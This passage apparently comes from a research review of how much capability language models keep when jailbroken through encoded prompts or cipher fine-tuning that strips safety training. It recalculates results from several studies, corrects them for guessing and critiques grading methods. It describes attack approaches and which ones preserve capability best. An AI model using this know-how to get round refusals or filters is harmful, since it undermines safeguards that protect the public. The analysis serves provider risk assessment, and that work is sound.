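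The correction is largest for weak models, so it can change how two models compare. If one model falls from 45% to 35% and another from 85% to 75%, both lose ten points, and their uncorrected relative losses are 22% and 12%. The correction raises these to 50% and 17%, so the weaker model's relative loss goes from about twice the stronger model's to three times.

Guessing also limits what we can conclude from the study by Nikolić and colleagues, because its formula does not correct for it. Llama 3.1 70B had a baseline of 79.2% on the four-option biology questions. If a jailbreak had removed all its knowledge, the model would still have scored about 25% by guessing, and the formula would have given a loss of only 68%. On the mathematics problems, where the model has to produce a number and guesses rarely succeed, the same damage would have given a loss of nearly 100%. The biology and mathematics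 figures are therefore on different scales.

If the evaluator has tested the model on a scrambled copy of the benchmark, the score on that copy is a better estimate of the guessing level than the theoretical 25%. If a score falls below the guessing level, typically because many answers were unreadable, the corrected score is negative, which makes little sense as a measure of ability. The evaluator can report the corrected score as zero and give the number of unreadable answers.

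### Grading long answers

Multiple-choice tests miss most writing errors, so an evaluator also needs tasks with long answers. A program can check some of these answers. For example, if a model writes encoded software, the evaluator can decode it and run it against a set of tests. However, someone has to read and judge most long answers.

Encoded answers should be decoded before grading, or the grade will depend partly on how well the grader reads the code. In *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), a language model translated disguised answers into plain English before another model graded them. This is convenient when the answers use many different codes, but a language model may replace garbled words with plausible guesses, as models in the *CipherBank* tests did. If the code follows a fixed rule, a short program can reverse it exactly and leave every mistake in place. Grading a copy with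 corrected spelling may also be worthwhile, since a human reader would understand most misspelled words.

Early research on jailbreaks mostly did not judge the quality of answers. Many studies searched the answer for phrases such as "I can't help with that" and counted the jailbreak as a success if they found none. Souly and colleagues showed how misleading this was when they used GPT-4 to try to reproduce an earlier report of a 43% success rate for requests translated into Scots Gaelic. Most of the answers they got were vacuous or incoherent.

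Their alternative, StrongREJECT, uses a language model to decide whether an answer is a refusal and to rate from 1 to 5 how specific and how convincing it is. The ratings are then put on a scale from 0 to 1, and the score is

score = (1 − refused) × (specific + convincing) / 2

where "refused" is 1 for a refusal and 0 otherwise. An answer rated 4 for being specific and 3 for being convincing has rescaled ratings of 0.75 and 0.5, and scores 0.625. A refusal scores zero, and so does an answer with the lowest rating on both counts. Five people rated answers to 60 of the forbidden requests, which gave 1,361 rated answers for comparison. On a scale from 0 to 1, the phrase search overrated answers by 0.484 on average, and StrongREJECT by 0.012.

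Refusals score zero, so a low average on forbidden requests may reflect frequent refusals or a lack of ability. Souly and colleagues separated the two by testing 37 jailbreaks in two experiments. One used forbidden requests on Dolphin, an open-weight model already trained not to refuse, and the other used 171 harmless exam questions on GPT-4o. Neither experiment gave the model a reason to refuse, so any drop in score had to come from lost ability. In both, the jailbreaks that were best at overcoming refusals in ordinary models tended to lower scores the most. This was early evidence of a capability loss, and Nikolić and colleagues published a formula for it a year later.

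A model can answer most harmful requests but answer few of them well. Nguyen and colleagues gave three small open-weight models harmful requests translated into four less common languages. The phrase search counted 96.0% of the attempts as successes, while a model following the StrongREJECT instructions counted 2.7%. The researchers read 50 final answers from one of the three models and found that 31 only translated the request back into English. A model using an encoded channel could well fail in the same way, by decoding the question and only repeating it.

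Mu (2026), in *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators*, compared six automatic graders on two sets of answers that people had already labelled. JADES, which divides a request into weighted sub-questions and grades each separately, agreed with the human labels on 92.3% of the first set and 95.2% of the second. StrongREJECT came second, with 89.5% and 93.0%. The two graders that relied on a model's overall verdict did worse. The percentages for the second set are less impressive than they look, because people had labelled only 73 of its 330 answers as successes, so a grader that rejected everything would have agreed with them 78% of the time. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) recommends correcting agreement for chance.

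These graders were built to decide whether a jailbreak worked. Measuring lost ability also requires comparing the score with that of unrestricted answers from the same model. *Constitutional Classifiers* did this by collecting a helpful-only model's answers to each question and listing the points they had in common. A grading model then counted how many of those points a new answer covered and compared the total with the helpful-only model's average. If that average were 12 points and an encoded answer covered 9, the model would have kept 75% of the detail.

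This method can overrate long answers. People who were paid to break the system found that very long answers gained points just by including more material, and the researchers concluded that many high-scoring answers were much less useful than the helpful-only ones. An evaluator can reduce the problem by asking both models for answers of the same length and deducting points for false statements. The helpful-only model's mistakes also carry over into the list, so an expert should check it before anyone uses it.

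### Can a model judge what it doesn't know?

StrongREJECT measures whether an answer is convincing, but a wrong answer can be very convincing. Nikolić and colleagues object that using a model as the judge is circular, because the judge may lack the expertise to recognise a good answer.

Some evidence supports the objection. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023) found that models graded mathematics badly when they did not know the answer, and that they sometimes copied the mistake they were supposed to catch. Current models have no trouble with problems of that kind, but they still struggle to grade answers on any subject at the edge of their knowledge. In *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad* (2025), a model's grades for answers to a Polish legal exam differed substantially from those of the expert examiners. One examiner said of an answer that "it looks legitimate until you read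 it carefully". *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* found that models were poor at spotting unsafe financial advice, though better at spotting obvious harms such as violence.

Giving the judge a correct answer to compare with should help, and the 2023 study proposed a version of this, but it isn't a complete remedy. *Judging Against the Reference* (2026) replaced the reference answers with wrong ones and found that even strong models often ignored the reference when it contradicted their beliefs. An evaluator would not normally supply a wrong reference, but a judge with a mistaken belief could also ignore a correct one.

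The judge may not need more knowledge than the model it grades if the aim is to measure lost capability rather than danger. The original model, working in plain text, could grade both its own answers and the decoded answers of the fine-tuned copy. It would miss errors caused by gaps in its own knowledge, but those should appear in both sets and largely cancel out. It would have a fair chance of catching errors that the copy made and the original would have avoided, which are the loss being measured. The comparison can still go wrong if the judge gives higher scores to text that resembles its own, or penalises typing errors that leave the meaning clear.

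The best check on these measurements is to have experts grade a random sample of perhaps 50 pairs of answers, without knowing which answers came from the encoded channel. The evaluator can then see whether the automatic grader finds a loss similar in size to the one the experts find. The typing errors may reveal which answers were encoded, so the experts should see the corrected copies.

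## What has been measured in fine-tuned models

Most of the published figures for capability loss from encoded fine-tuning come from three studies. In the first, from 2024, GPT-4 lost about a fifth of its score on a school science test, or 29% after correction for guessing. The most recent, from 2026, reports a loss of about 5% for a newer model on harder tests. Much of the difference comes from how the researchers trained the models. Some of the figures also change considerably when recalculated.

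### GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 Turbo in 2024

Halawi and colleagues tested GPT-4 on ARC-Challenge, a set of 1,172 school-level multiple-choice science questions, nearly all with four options. They encoded the questions and options, included five worked examples in each prompt, and told the model to reply only in the code. One version of the model, which had learned the code but still refused about three quarters of encoded harmful requests, got 80.5% of the questions right. Another version, which had lost almost all of its safety training, got 75.3%. The second figure is the relevant one for judging the danger, because only that version would answer nearly any harmful request.

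OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) provides the baseline, a score of 96.3% for ordinary GPT-4 on the same benchmark in plain text. The version without safety training scored 21.0 percentage points lower, a loss of 22% of the baseline score. Guessing would get about 25% of the questions right, so the original model scored 71.3 points above chance, and the chance-corrected loss is 21.0 / 71.3, or 29%. For the version that scored 80.5%, the loss is 16% before correction and 22% after.

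The baseline differs slightly from the encoded test. OpenAI put 25 worked examples in the prompt instead of five, and it tested GPT-4 before training with human feedback, while Halawi and colleagues fine-tuned the model after that training. These differences probably matter little. OpenAI found that GPT-4 did about equally well on multiple-choice exams before and after the training, and even if the right baseline were two points lower, the corrected loss would only fall from 29% to 27%.

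GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 85.2% on the questions in plain text and 26.0% when they were encoded. Corrected for guessing, this is a loss of 98%. The uncorrected loss is 69%, which would suggest that the model kept almost a third of its ability. With 1,172 questions, the 95% confidence interval for the encoded score runs from about 23.5% to 28.5%. This range includes the 25% expected from guessing, so the model may well have been guessing throughout.

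The loss also depends on the code. GPT-4 scored 84.3% with a second code, a corrected loss of 17%. Halawi and colleagues tested the fine-tuned models only on encoded questions, so their figures reflect both the difficulty of using the code and any general damage from the training.

### A higher score with worse answers

The team also trained a variant of GPT-4 in a different way. It scored 84.0% on encoded ARC-Challenge, compared with 80.5% for the main model before its safety training was removed. The researchers had the impression that the variant wrote worse answers, although its higher score suggests it is more capable.

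Halawi and colleagues compared the two models on 100 ordinary requests that neither had seen in training. GPT-4 picked the better answer in each pair for accuracy and style, and was not told which model had written which. It picked the main model's answer 58.2% of the time. The researchers suggest that this result differs from the ARC-Challenge result because ARC-Challenge tests comprehension and recall, while the comparison tested how well the models write long answers.

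That explanation is plausible, but the evidence for it is weak. With 100 comparisons, the confidence interval for the 58.2% runs from about 48% to 68%, so the judge may have had no real preference. The judge also gave a single verdict covering both accuracy and style, so the result could reflect worse writing without any loss of knowledge.

The difference on the benchmark is also uncertain. Sampling error alone gives a range from less than half a point to nearly seven points, and that doesn't account for the possibility that a second training run of the same model could have scored differently. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026), a study of fine-tuning for a language with little available text, found that training noise dominated accuracy on a translated benchmark and that the format of the answers distorted it. Evaluators should train each model more than once where possible, and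 should compare long answers before deciding which model has lost less.

### The gap between small and large models

The 2025 paper *Towards Safeguarding LLM Fine-tuning APIs against Cipher Attacks* repeated the ARC-Challenge test with a different cipher on two Llama models and two OpenAI models. The table lists its results under those from 2024. The losses are recalculated, and random guessing would score 25%.

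| Model | Year of study | Plain text | Encoded | Loss | Chance-corrected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 2024 | 85.2% | 26.0% | 69% | 98% |
| GPT-4 (without safety training) | 2024 | 96.3% | 75.3% | 22% | 29% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 2025 | 83.4% | 24% | 71% | 100% |
| GPT-4o mini | 2025 | 90.4% | 45% | 50% | 69% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 2025 | 94.8% | 61% | 36% | 48% |
| GPT-4 | 2025 | 96.3% | 70% | 27% | 37% |

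Among the four models tested in 2025, the gap between plain and encoded scores shrinks from 59 percentage points to 26 as the plain-text score rises. Encoded scores differ by 46 points across the models, while plain-text scores differ by only 13 because most of the questions are easy even for the weakest model. Models with similar plain-text scores can differ much more on encoded questions. Llama 3.1 70B and GPT-4 are less than two points apart in plain text and nine points apart when the questions are encoded.

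The researchers call the pattern a scaling law, which is a strong term for a result from four models and one code. OpenAI has not published the sizes of its two models, so only the two Llama models directly show an effect of size. The researchers warn that the trend may not continue in stronger models or on harder tasks, and recommend that developers keep measuring it.

The two studies also differ on GPT-4, whose corrected loss on the same questions is 29% in one and 37% in the other. They used different codes and different training runs, and nobody has tested which matters more. Someone comparing figures from different studies should expect differences at least this large, even for the same model.

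The 2025 study's average loss would have been higher if it had counted the two codes it dropped as losses of about 100%. But that average would be of little use to a provider, because a malicious customer can choose a code that the model handles well. The researchers also expect future models to learn more sophisticated codes. An evaluator should therefore report the failed codes separately and retest them on each new model.

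### Claude Haiku 4.5 and Qwen3

Sel, He and colleagues (2026) report in *Trojan-Speak* that Claude Haiku 4.5 kept about 95% of its benchmark scores after encoded fine-tuning, while small models lost far more. They compared each original model's scores in plain text with its fine-tuned copy's scores in the encoded channel. The benchmarks were MATH-500 (competition mathematics problems), MMLU-Pro (multiple-choice questions on many subjects) and GPQA Diamond (198 graduate-level science questions with four options each). Besides Haiku, they tested four sizes of Qwen3, a family of open-weight models.

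| Model | MATH-500 loss | MMLU-Pro loss | GPQA Diamond, plain to encoded | GPQA loss | GPQA loss, chance-corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 3.2% | 5.1% | 65.7% to 62.6% | 4.7% | 7.6% |
| Qwen3 32B | 5.2% | 6.2% | 53.3% to 48.4% | 9.2% | 17.3% |
| Qwen3 14B | 8.8% | 7.6% | 46.8% to 41.2% | 12.0% | 25.7% |
| Qwen3 8B | 22.3% | 14.8% | 44.8% to 23.7% | 47.1% | 100% |
| Qwen3 4B | 30.4% | 15.1% | 39.8% to 21.6% | 45.7% | 100% |

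The four Qwen3 models provide better evidence for an effect of size than the 2025 results, because they belong to one family and went through the same procedure. The effect is clearest in the mathematics scores, since guessing hardly helps there. The loss in these scores falls steadily from 30.4% for the smallest model to 5.2% for the largest.

On GPQA Diamond, the correction for guessing makes a large difference. Haiku's loss rises from 4.7% to 7.6%, which is still small. Qwen3 8B scored 23.7% in the code, which Sel and colleagues describe as 53% of its original performance. But that score is no better than guessing, so it is not evidence that the model kept any of its ability in graduate-level science. The same applies to Qwen3 4B, for which they report 55%.

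These two models had learned the code, since they still solved 59% and 64% of encoded mathematics problems, which would be impossible without reading the questions. Perhaps they could use the code for familiar kinds of problem but had too little capacity left for the hardest ones. Sel and colleagues similarly suggest that a model needs a certain size to maintain the encoding and reason about something complex at the same time. The GPQA results for small models are also imprecise. Qwen3 4B started only 15 points above the guessing level, and on 198 questions the sampling error of a single score is about seven points either way.

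The study's abstract puts the loss at less than 5% for models with at least 14 billion weights. The Qwen3 scores don't support this. The 14-billion-weight model lost 7.6% to 12.0% before any correction, and the 32-billion-weight model lost 5.2% to 9.2%. If the abstract's figure is in percentage points, the larger model fits, with drops of 4.5 to 4.9 points, but the smaller one still doesn't. Only Haiku roughly fits the claim, though it lost 5.1% on MMLU-Pro.

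Haiku's figure on GPQA Diamond is uncertain too. The drop of 3.1 points equals about six questions. If each score came from a single independent run, the 95% confidence interval would extend from a gain of about 6 points to a loss of about 13. Sel and colleagues averaged several answers to each question, which should narrow this range, as should comparing the same questions in both runs. Even so, the range would probably be too wide to distinguish a corrected loss of 7.6% from one of 3% or 12%.

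An appendix to the study lists the fine-tuned Haiku's score on GPQA Diamond as 57.8% instead of 62.6%. With that score, the loss is 12% before correction and 19% after. The scores might differ because the researchers scored this benchmark both by the average of five answers and by the majority answer. A risk assessment that uses the result should give both figures.

Even the larger loss is well below the 33.1% average that Zhu and colleagues found for prompted jailbreaks on the same model, with refusals included. A provider who had relied on that average would probably have thought the fine-tuned model much weaker than it was.

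Sel and colleagues also gave expert-written questions about dangerous science to the fine-tuned model and a helpful-only version of Haiku, and graded the answers against a rubric. The fine-tuned model scored 4.7% lower than the helpful-only version, the same relative loss as on GPQA Diamond before correction. This gives some support for using harmless questions to estimate the loss on harmful ones, but it comes from one model and one set of questions, and grading against a rubric doesn't test whether instructions would work in practice.

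### Did earlier studies find losses above 25%?

Sel and colleagues contrast their result with earlier work, which they say reports losses of more than 25% on reasoning benchmarks. The conference summary of *Trojan-Speak* repeats the claim that earlier attacks made a model lose "over a quarter of its reasoning ability". A larger loss in the earlier work makes their improvement look larger.

The first of the two studies cited for the claim is the 2024 work on GPT-4, where the loss was 22% for the model without safety training and 16% for the other version. Of the GPT-4 figures, only the loss corrected for guessing, 29%, exceeds a quarter, and Sel and colleagues did not make that correction to their own figures. GPT-3.5 Turbo lost far more than 25%, but it had barely learned the code. ARC-Challenge is a weak test of reasoning, since many of its questions need little more than school knowledge.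 The second study, *All Code, No Thought*, examined whether models can reason in code and did not measure how much capability models lose when safety training is removed.

The 2025 study, which is not cited for the claim, comes closer to supporting it. It found an uncorrected loss of 27% for GPT-4 and larger losses for the other three models. The claim doesn't hold for fine-tuning on unencoded data, which removed refusals with almost no loss of capability in the tests by Nikolić and colleagues.

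The best evidence for a large loss comes from an experiment by Sel and colleagues, who repeated the 2024 procedure on Claude Haiku 4.5 with as many training steps as they used for their own method. Haiku's score on ARC-Challenge fell from 96.2% to 76.5%, a relative loss of 20%, or 28% when corrected for guessing. Its score on GPQA Diamond fell from 65.7% to 29.1%, a relative loss of 56%, or 90% when corrected. The model therefore lost more than a quarter of its ability on hard questions under the earlier procedure, but this loss could not have appeared in the 2024 study, which used only an easy benchmark.

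On the expert-written questions about dangerous science, that model scored 69% lower than the helpful-only version. Some of that gap may come from answers that a safety filter blocked, which counted as zero. Still, the loss is much closer to the one on GPQA Diamond than to the one on ARC-Challenge, so an evaluator who had tested the model only on ARC-Challenge would have badly underestimated the loss on harmful questions too.

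The repeat also helps explain why the losses fell so much between 2024 and 2026. With the older procedure, Haiku's corrected loss on ARC-Challenge was 28%, almost the same as GPT-4's 29% two years earlier. With the newer procedure, Haiku scored 93.6%, a corrected loss of 4%. On this benchmark, the improvement came from the training method rather than the newer model. A provider that tests its own model with a weak method may therefore find a reassuringly large loss that a more skilled customer would avoid, so it should treat the result as an upper limit on what such a customer would lose on that test.

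## What has been measured when the encoding is only in the prompt

Anyone with ordinary access to a model can put a code in a prompt, so Zhu and colleagues could test 28 jailbreaks on models as strong as Claude Opus 4.6. Their May 2026 study is the main evidence that the capability loss shrinks as models improve, and it supports that conclusion for Claude models answering exam questions. However, the average for the strongest model depends heavily on one small benchmark, and a preliminary test on longer tasks found a much larger loss.

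### How the study worked

The 28 jailbreaks came from published research, Anthropic's bug bounty programme, and government testers in Britain and the United States. Nineteen used a code. The researchers applied all 28 to harmless multiple-choice questions from five benchmarks. Two of the benchmarks, GPQA Diamond and the biology part of WMDP, also appear in the studies above. The other three are VCT Text, the text-only part of a virology test; ProtocolQA, which covers laboratory procedures; and CloningScenarios, which covers copying pieces of DNA.

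The five models are all Claude models from Anthropic, from the small Haiku 4.5 to Opus 4.6. The strongest model scored well below its published results in the standard set-up, so the researchers ran it again at maximum thinking effort.

Tests of the encoded jailbreaks put the question in code but left the answer options in plain text. The model gave its final choice as a single letter, so its errors in writing the code hardly affected the scores. Readable options also help a model that can't read the question, because it can sometimes rule out an implausible one. The fine-tuning studies that used ARC-Challenge encoded the options too, which makes the test harder.

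### Points and percentages

The table averages the published scores over the five benchmarks.

| Model | Without jailbreak | With jailbreak | Loss in points | Relative loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Haiku 4.5 | 61.2% | 40.8% | 20.4 | 33.1% |
| Sonnet 4 | 67.9% | 51.9% | 16.0 | 24.3% |
| Sonnet 4.5 | 70.2% | 57.3% | 12.8 | 18.6% |
| Opus 4.5 | 77.6% | 68.4% | 9.2 | 11.8% |
| Opus 4.6 | 77.8% | 68.8% | 8.9 | 11.4% |
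| Opus 4.6, maximum thinking | 83.6% | 76.5% | 7.1 | 7.7% |

Zhu and colleagues write both the loss in points and the relative loss with a percent sign, so the two are easy to confuse. The same drop in points is a larger relative loss for a weaker model, because its normal score is lower. A drop of 7.1 points would be a relative loss of about 12% for Haiku. From the weakest model to the strongest configuration, the loss in points falls to about a third of its size and the relative loss to less than a quarter.

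Dividing 7.1 by 83.6 gives 8.5%, slightly more than the 7.7% in the table, which is the average of the relative losses on the five benchmarks. Opus 4.6 lost most on the benchmark where it normally scores highest, and averaging relative losses gives that benchmark slightly less weight.

Neither figure accounts for guessing. The correction is easy for GPQA Diamond and WMDP, which have four options per question. With this correction, Haiku's loss on GPQA Diamond rises from 39% to 64%, while the loss for Opus 4.6 at maximum thinking rises only from 5.5% to 7.6%. On WMDP, the corrected losses are 47% for Haiku and 3% for Opus 4.6. The difference between weak and strong models is therefore larger than in the published percentages.

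A jailbroken model's remaining score may matter more to a provider than the percentage it lost. On every benchmark, Opus 4.6 at maximum thinking scored higher on average with a jailbreak than Sonnet 4.5 did without one.

### Longer thinking or a stronger model?

The fall from 33.1% to 7.7% reflects both newer models and longer thinking, because only Opus 4.6 had a run at maximum thinking. In the standard set-up, Opus 4.6 lost 11.4%, almost the same as Opus 4.5. Letting it think for longer reduced the loss to 7.7%.

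Model strength still has a large effect without that last step, since the loss falls from 33.1% to 11.4% across models in the standard set-up. But Haiku's loss at maximum thinking is unknown. A provider may overestimate a small model's loss unless it tests the model with as much thinking as a customer could buy.

### One benchmark behind most of the average

At maximum thinking, Opus 4.6 scored 97.0% on CloningScenarios without a jailbreak and 73.2% with one, a relative loss of 25%. Its average loss on the other four benchmarks was 3.5%. CloningScenarios therefore accounts for nearly two thirds of the 7.7% average loss across all five.

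CloningScenarios is a small test to have that much weight. Its scores without a jailbreak are all multiples of 1/33, which suggests that it has 33 questions and that 97.0% means 32 correct answers. With 30 correct instead, the loss on this benchmark would have been 19% and the overall average 6.7%.

The researchers tried ten styles of prompt and kept the best result for each jailbreak, which adds to the uncertainty. They did the same for the runs without a jailbreak, so the comparison is fair in that respect. Still, the highest of several noisy scores tends to be too high, a bias that *The Capability Frontier* (2026), a study of 21 models, corrects for in its own estimates. If all ten prompts were equally good, the true accuracy was 70% and chance affected each run independently, the best score would exceed the true accuracy by about 12 points on a 33-question test and by about 5 points on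 the 198 questions of GPQA Diamond. The real effect should be smaller, because all ten runs used the same questions.

Some of this bias cancels out because it raises the scores both with and without a jailbreak. But all 28 losses on a benchmark are calculated from the same score without a jailbreak, so one lucky run makes all of them too large. The 97.0% may have come from such a run. It was measured with the prompt that told the model to decode the question before answering, although the question in that run was not encoded.

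The questions may also explain part of the drop. *LABBench2* (2026), which describes a successor to the benchmark, calls CloningScenarios very difficult and notes that specialised tools helped with many of its questions. The questions are also long, and a typical jailbreak added nearly 16,000 tokens to them, compared with about 2,000 on GPQA Diamond. The researchers limited each response to 16,384 tokens, so a model that worked through a text that long piece by piece could have run out of room before finishing.

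Without this benchmark, the loss would fall from 34% for Haiku to 3.5% for Opus 4.6 at maximum thinking, which would strengthen the researchers' conclusion. But evaluators have reason to keep it. Its questions come from real laboratory projects, so it may be the closest of the five to the work that worries providers.

The averages also hide large differences between jailbreaks. The strongest attack tested reduced the strongest configuration's performance by about 2%. The two attacks in *Constitutional Classifiers++* lowered Claude Opus 4's score on GPQA Diamond from 74.2% to 49% and 32.3%, losses of 34% and 56%. Sonnet 4.5, which also scored 74.2% without a jailbreak, lost 24% on average across the 28 jailbreaks. An average that counts every jailbreak equally probably overstates the loss for a competent attacker, who can avoid the ones that reduce performance most.

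### Which models and tasks lose most

To find out why stronger models lost less, Zhu and colleagues examined transcripts from GPQA Diamond for Haiku 4.5, Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. How well a model decoded the question correlated strongly with how well it answered (0.793, where 1 is a perfect relationship and 0 is none). Opus 4.5 could decode four codes that Haiku 4.5 could not. This is good evidence that misreading causes much of the loss in weaker models, though the correlation probably exaggerates the effect. Stronger models are better at both decoding and science, so the two would rise together to some extent even if neither affected the other.

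The capability loss from the nine jailbreaks without a code dropped sharply between Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 4 and then stayed below 10%, while the loss from the more complex codes declined gradually. A few codes remained hard for every model. Results from another model family give some support to the finding that jailbreaks without a code cause little loss. *Exploring Jailbreak Vulnerability Across Depth-Based Dynamic Inference in Large Language Models* (2026) tested one such attack on two small Llama-based models. Scores on six benchmarks stayed largely stable, except for one benchmark on one of the models, so even a weak model need not lose much capability if it can read the question.

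Zhu and colleagues also found larger losses on tasks that require reasoning. They measured how much each task depends on reasoning by comparing the best score from a prompt that allowed it with the score from a prompt that asked for an immediate answer. For each benchmark, the next table gives this difference, the amount of text a typical jailbreak added, and the average relative loss across all the models.

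| Benchmark | Gain from reasoning | Tokens added (median) | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProtocolQA | 7 points | 1,297 | 11.6% |
| WMDP Bio | 1 point | 1,326 | 12.0% |
| VCT Text | 7 points | 2,054 | 19.3% |
| GPQA Diamond | 25 points | 2,226 | 21.8% |
| CloningScenarios | 17 points | 15,837 | 24.6% |

The loss on GPQA Diamond, where reasoning helps most, was nearly twice the loss on WMDP, which mainly tests recall. Correcting for guessing raises the losses to 33% and 17%, which hardly changes the ratio. The pattern was strong in Sonnet 4.5 and the two Opus models but absent in Haiku, which lost about a third or more on nearly everything. The researchers think Haiku usually failed to decode the question, so it rarely got as far as reasoning about it.

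They call the pattern suggestive because there are only five benchmarks, which also differ in other ways. One difference is the amount of added text, which fits the losses slightly better than the gain from reasoning does. Ranking the benchmarks by added text gives the same order as ranking them by average loss, while ranking them by the gain from reasoning puts two pairs in the wrong order. Questions that need a lot of reasoning also tend to be long, and long questions become much longer when encoded. An evaluator could separate the two effects by encoding easy and hard questions of the same length.

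The number of tokens a jailbreak added also predicted how much it reduced capability, with a rank correlation of 0.69 overall. The correlation was 0.59 among the 19 jailbreaks that used a code and 0.72 among the other nine, so the difference between the two groups does not explain it. After accounting for length, the researchers found no clear effect of how unusual the text looked.

The added tokens include both the encoded question and the instructions around it, and the study has no run that separates them. In *Refusing Everything Looks Safe*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) recommend putting the plain-text question inside the same instructions as a control. They used this control to study refusals in four small open-weight models. Two of the models stopped distinguishing harmful requests from harmless ones in their refusals because of the instructions, and a third did so because of the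 altered characters. In a capability test, the same control would show how much of the loss comes from the encoding itself.

### Longer tasks

Much of the misuse that providers fear would take many steps, while exam questions need only one answer. Zhu and colleagues therefore ran a preliminary test on open-ended biology tasks, using a helpful-only version of Opus 4.6 as an agent that could use tools and delegate work to other agents. They tried nine jailbreaks, five of which used a code, on 30 tasks each. The average loss was 40%, compared with 8–15% for Opus 4.6 on the exam questions. Refusals can't explain much of the difference, because the model was helpful-only.

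The 40% figure is rough. The model scored 58.6% without a jailbreak, and with 30 tasks the margin of error on that score could be as much as 18 points. Losses for individual jailbreaks ranged from 1.7% to 75.6%. The researchers attribute one jailbreak's loss to its text overriding the task instructions, a problem that a better adaptation might avoid.

The agents also kept slipping back into plain text, staying in code for between 27.5% and 76.5% of their turns, depending on the code used. An agent that worked entirely in code might have done worse. But the researchers tried only one way of adapting the jailbreaks from single questions, and they expect that a more skilled attacker could keep more of the model's ability. The result is a good reason to test long tasks, but too uncertain to use as an estimate of the loss.

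### Why an earlier study found no effect of model strength

Nikolić and colleagues had found similarly high losses in all three sizes of Llama 3.1, which seems to contradict the trend in the Claude models. The results may differ because the studies covered different ranges of ability. The largest Llama scored 82.8% on WMDP without a jailbreak, and Haiku 4.5, the weakest of the Claude models, scored 82.2%. The comparison is approximate because the prompts differed. Still, the loss could remain high in models up to about that level and fall only in stronger ones.

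The fine-tuning evidence counts against this explanation. When researchers taught a code to two of the same Llama models in 2025, the larger model lost much less capability than the smaller one. Model strength therefore already affected the loss in that range, at least for codes.

The kind of jailbreak is a more likely reason. In the earlier study, the jailbreaks that reduced capability most could lose part of the question, whatever the model. Zhu and colleagues used fixed templates and codes that kept the whole question, so a model that was better at reading them could recover more of it.

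How refusals were scored may also contribute, since only Zhu and colleagues counted them as errors. If weaker models refuse more often when they can't read the text, this method will show a larger loss for them even when the answers they do give are equally good.

The two studies' findings on task difficulty also differ but hardly conflict. The earlier study compared easy and hard mathematics problems and found no clear trend. Nearly all mathematics requires reasoning, so that comparison could not show a difference between reasoning and recall.

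### Other models and harmful questions

Zhu and colleagues tested only Claude, though they expect the same trend in other model families. As of early December 2026, nobody seems to have published a replication on newer models or another company's models. Model families can differ considerably in how well they follow unusual restrictions on their output. In *investigating encoded reasoning in llms*, a one-week student project, Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT 5.2 had to reason in rhyme, in short words or with a small vocabulary. The two models differed widely in how much this hurt their answers, and the students could not explain why. The project is weak evidence, but it suggests that a provider shouldn't apply the Claude percentages to its own model.

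The researchers also assume that a loss on harmless biology questions predicts the loss on harmful ones. The best support for this is the close match Sel and colleagues found in their fine-tuned Haiku. Nobody has published a similar check for the 28 prompted jailbreaks.

### What carries over to fine-tuned models

Claude Haiku 4.5 was tested on GPQA Diamond in both prompting and fine-tuning studies, and its plain-text scores were nearly the same (64.6% and 65.7%). With prompted jailbreaks, its score fell to 39.1% on average. After encoded fine-tuning, it scored 62.6% with the newer training procedure (57.8% according to the study's appendix) and 29.1% with the older one. The comparison is rough because the prompted average includes jailbreaks that don't use encoding. Even so, the prompted result falls between the two fine-tuning results, so the loss from prompting is neither an upper nor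 a lower limit on the loss from fine-tuning.

Difficulty reading the code is the prompt-only result least likely to carry over to fine-tuned models, because training can remove most of it. *Unsupervised decoding of encoded reasoning using language model interpretability* (2025) reports that researchers could not get four open-weight models, including Llama 3.3 70B and DeepSeek-R1, to reason legibly through prompting in ROT13, a code that moves each letter 13 places. The models failed even when asked for the capital of Hawaii. Claude 3.5 Haiku could follow the same prompts, but the researchers had to use fine-tuning for the open-weight models.

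*Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs* (2026) provides more direct evidence. It used a probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activations instead of its text, to recognise harmful content in five codes. After a Llama 3.1 model was fine-tuned on the codes, the probe ranked a harmful text above a harmless one 98.85% of the time, compared with 99.90% in plain text. The model had evidently learned to extract the general meaning. But recognising that a text is harmful is easier than reading every number in it correctly, so the model may still make smaller reading errors.

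Fine-tuning should also remove most refusals. Zhang and colleagues found that Llama 3.1 8B refused 10% of harmless requests in plain text and 99% of the same requests when they were encoded. For Qwen 2.5 7B, the share rose only from 11% to 30%. If Haiku reacted similarly to some of the 19 codes, part of its 33.1% loss came from refusals that a customer could remove by fine-tuning.

The effect of input length should carry over only in part, because fine-tuning shortens the instructions but not the encoded question.

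The effects of model strength and reasoning demand probably carry over to fine-tuning, because the fine-tuning studies found them independently. Larger Qwen3 models lost less than smaller ones, and Haiku with the older training procedure lost far more on GPQA Diamond than on school science. The size of each effect has to be measured on the fine-tuned model itself. Those tests also have to cover general damage from the training and errors in writing long encoded answers, neither of which the prompting study could measure properly.

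## How much the loss should count in a risk assessment

A provider should give the capability loss no weight by default. If the provider has measured a loss, it should count that loss only for the model, training method and kind of task it tested. Even then, the remaining ability matters more than the share lost, because a strong model can lose some ability and still be more useful to an attacker than any model they could download.

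### Where a discount would enter a safety case

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Google DeepMind, 2025) describes two ways a developer can argue that a model is safe from misuse. In an inability case, the developer argues that the model isn't capable enough to cause severe harm. If the model is capable enough, the developer has to argue that its safeguards prevent misuse. The developer could use a capability loss in either argument, by claiming that the model is too weak to be dangerous when it works in encoded text or that the loss adds to the protection from filters.

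Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025), in *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, work through an invented case of the second kind, for an assistant that could help novices cause large-scale harm. The developer estimates the risk with and without the assistant, and the difference is the harm that the assistant adds. In simplified form:

added harm = attempts × (chance of success with the model − chance without it) × damage per success

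The full calculation also includes how long people are willing to keep trying, since their chance of success rises with time.

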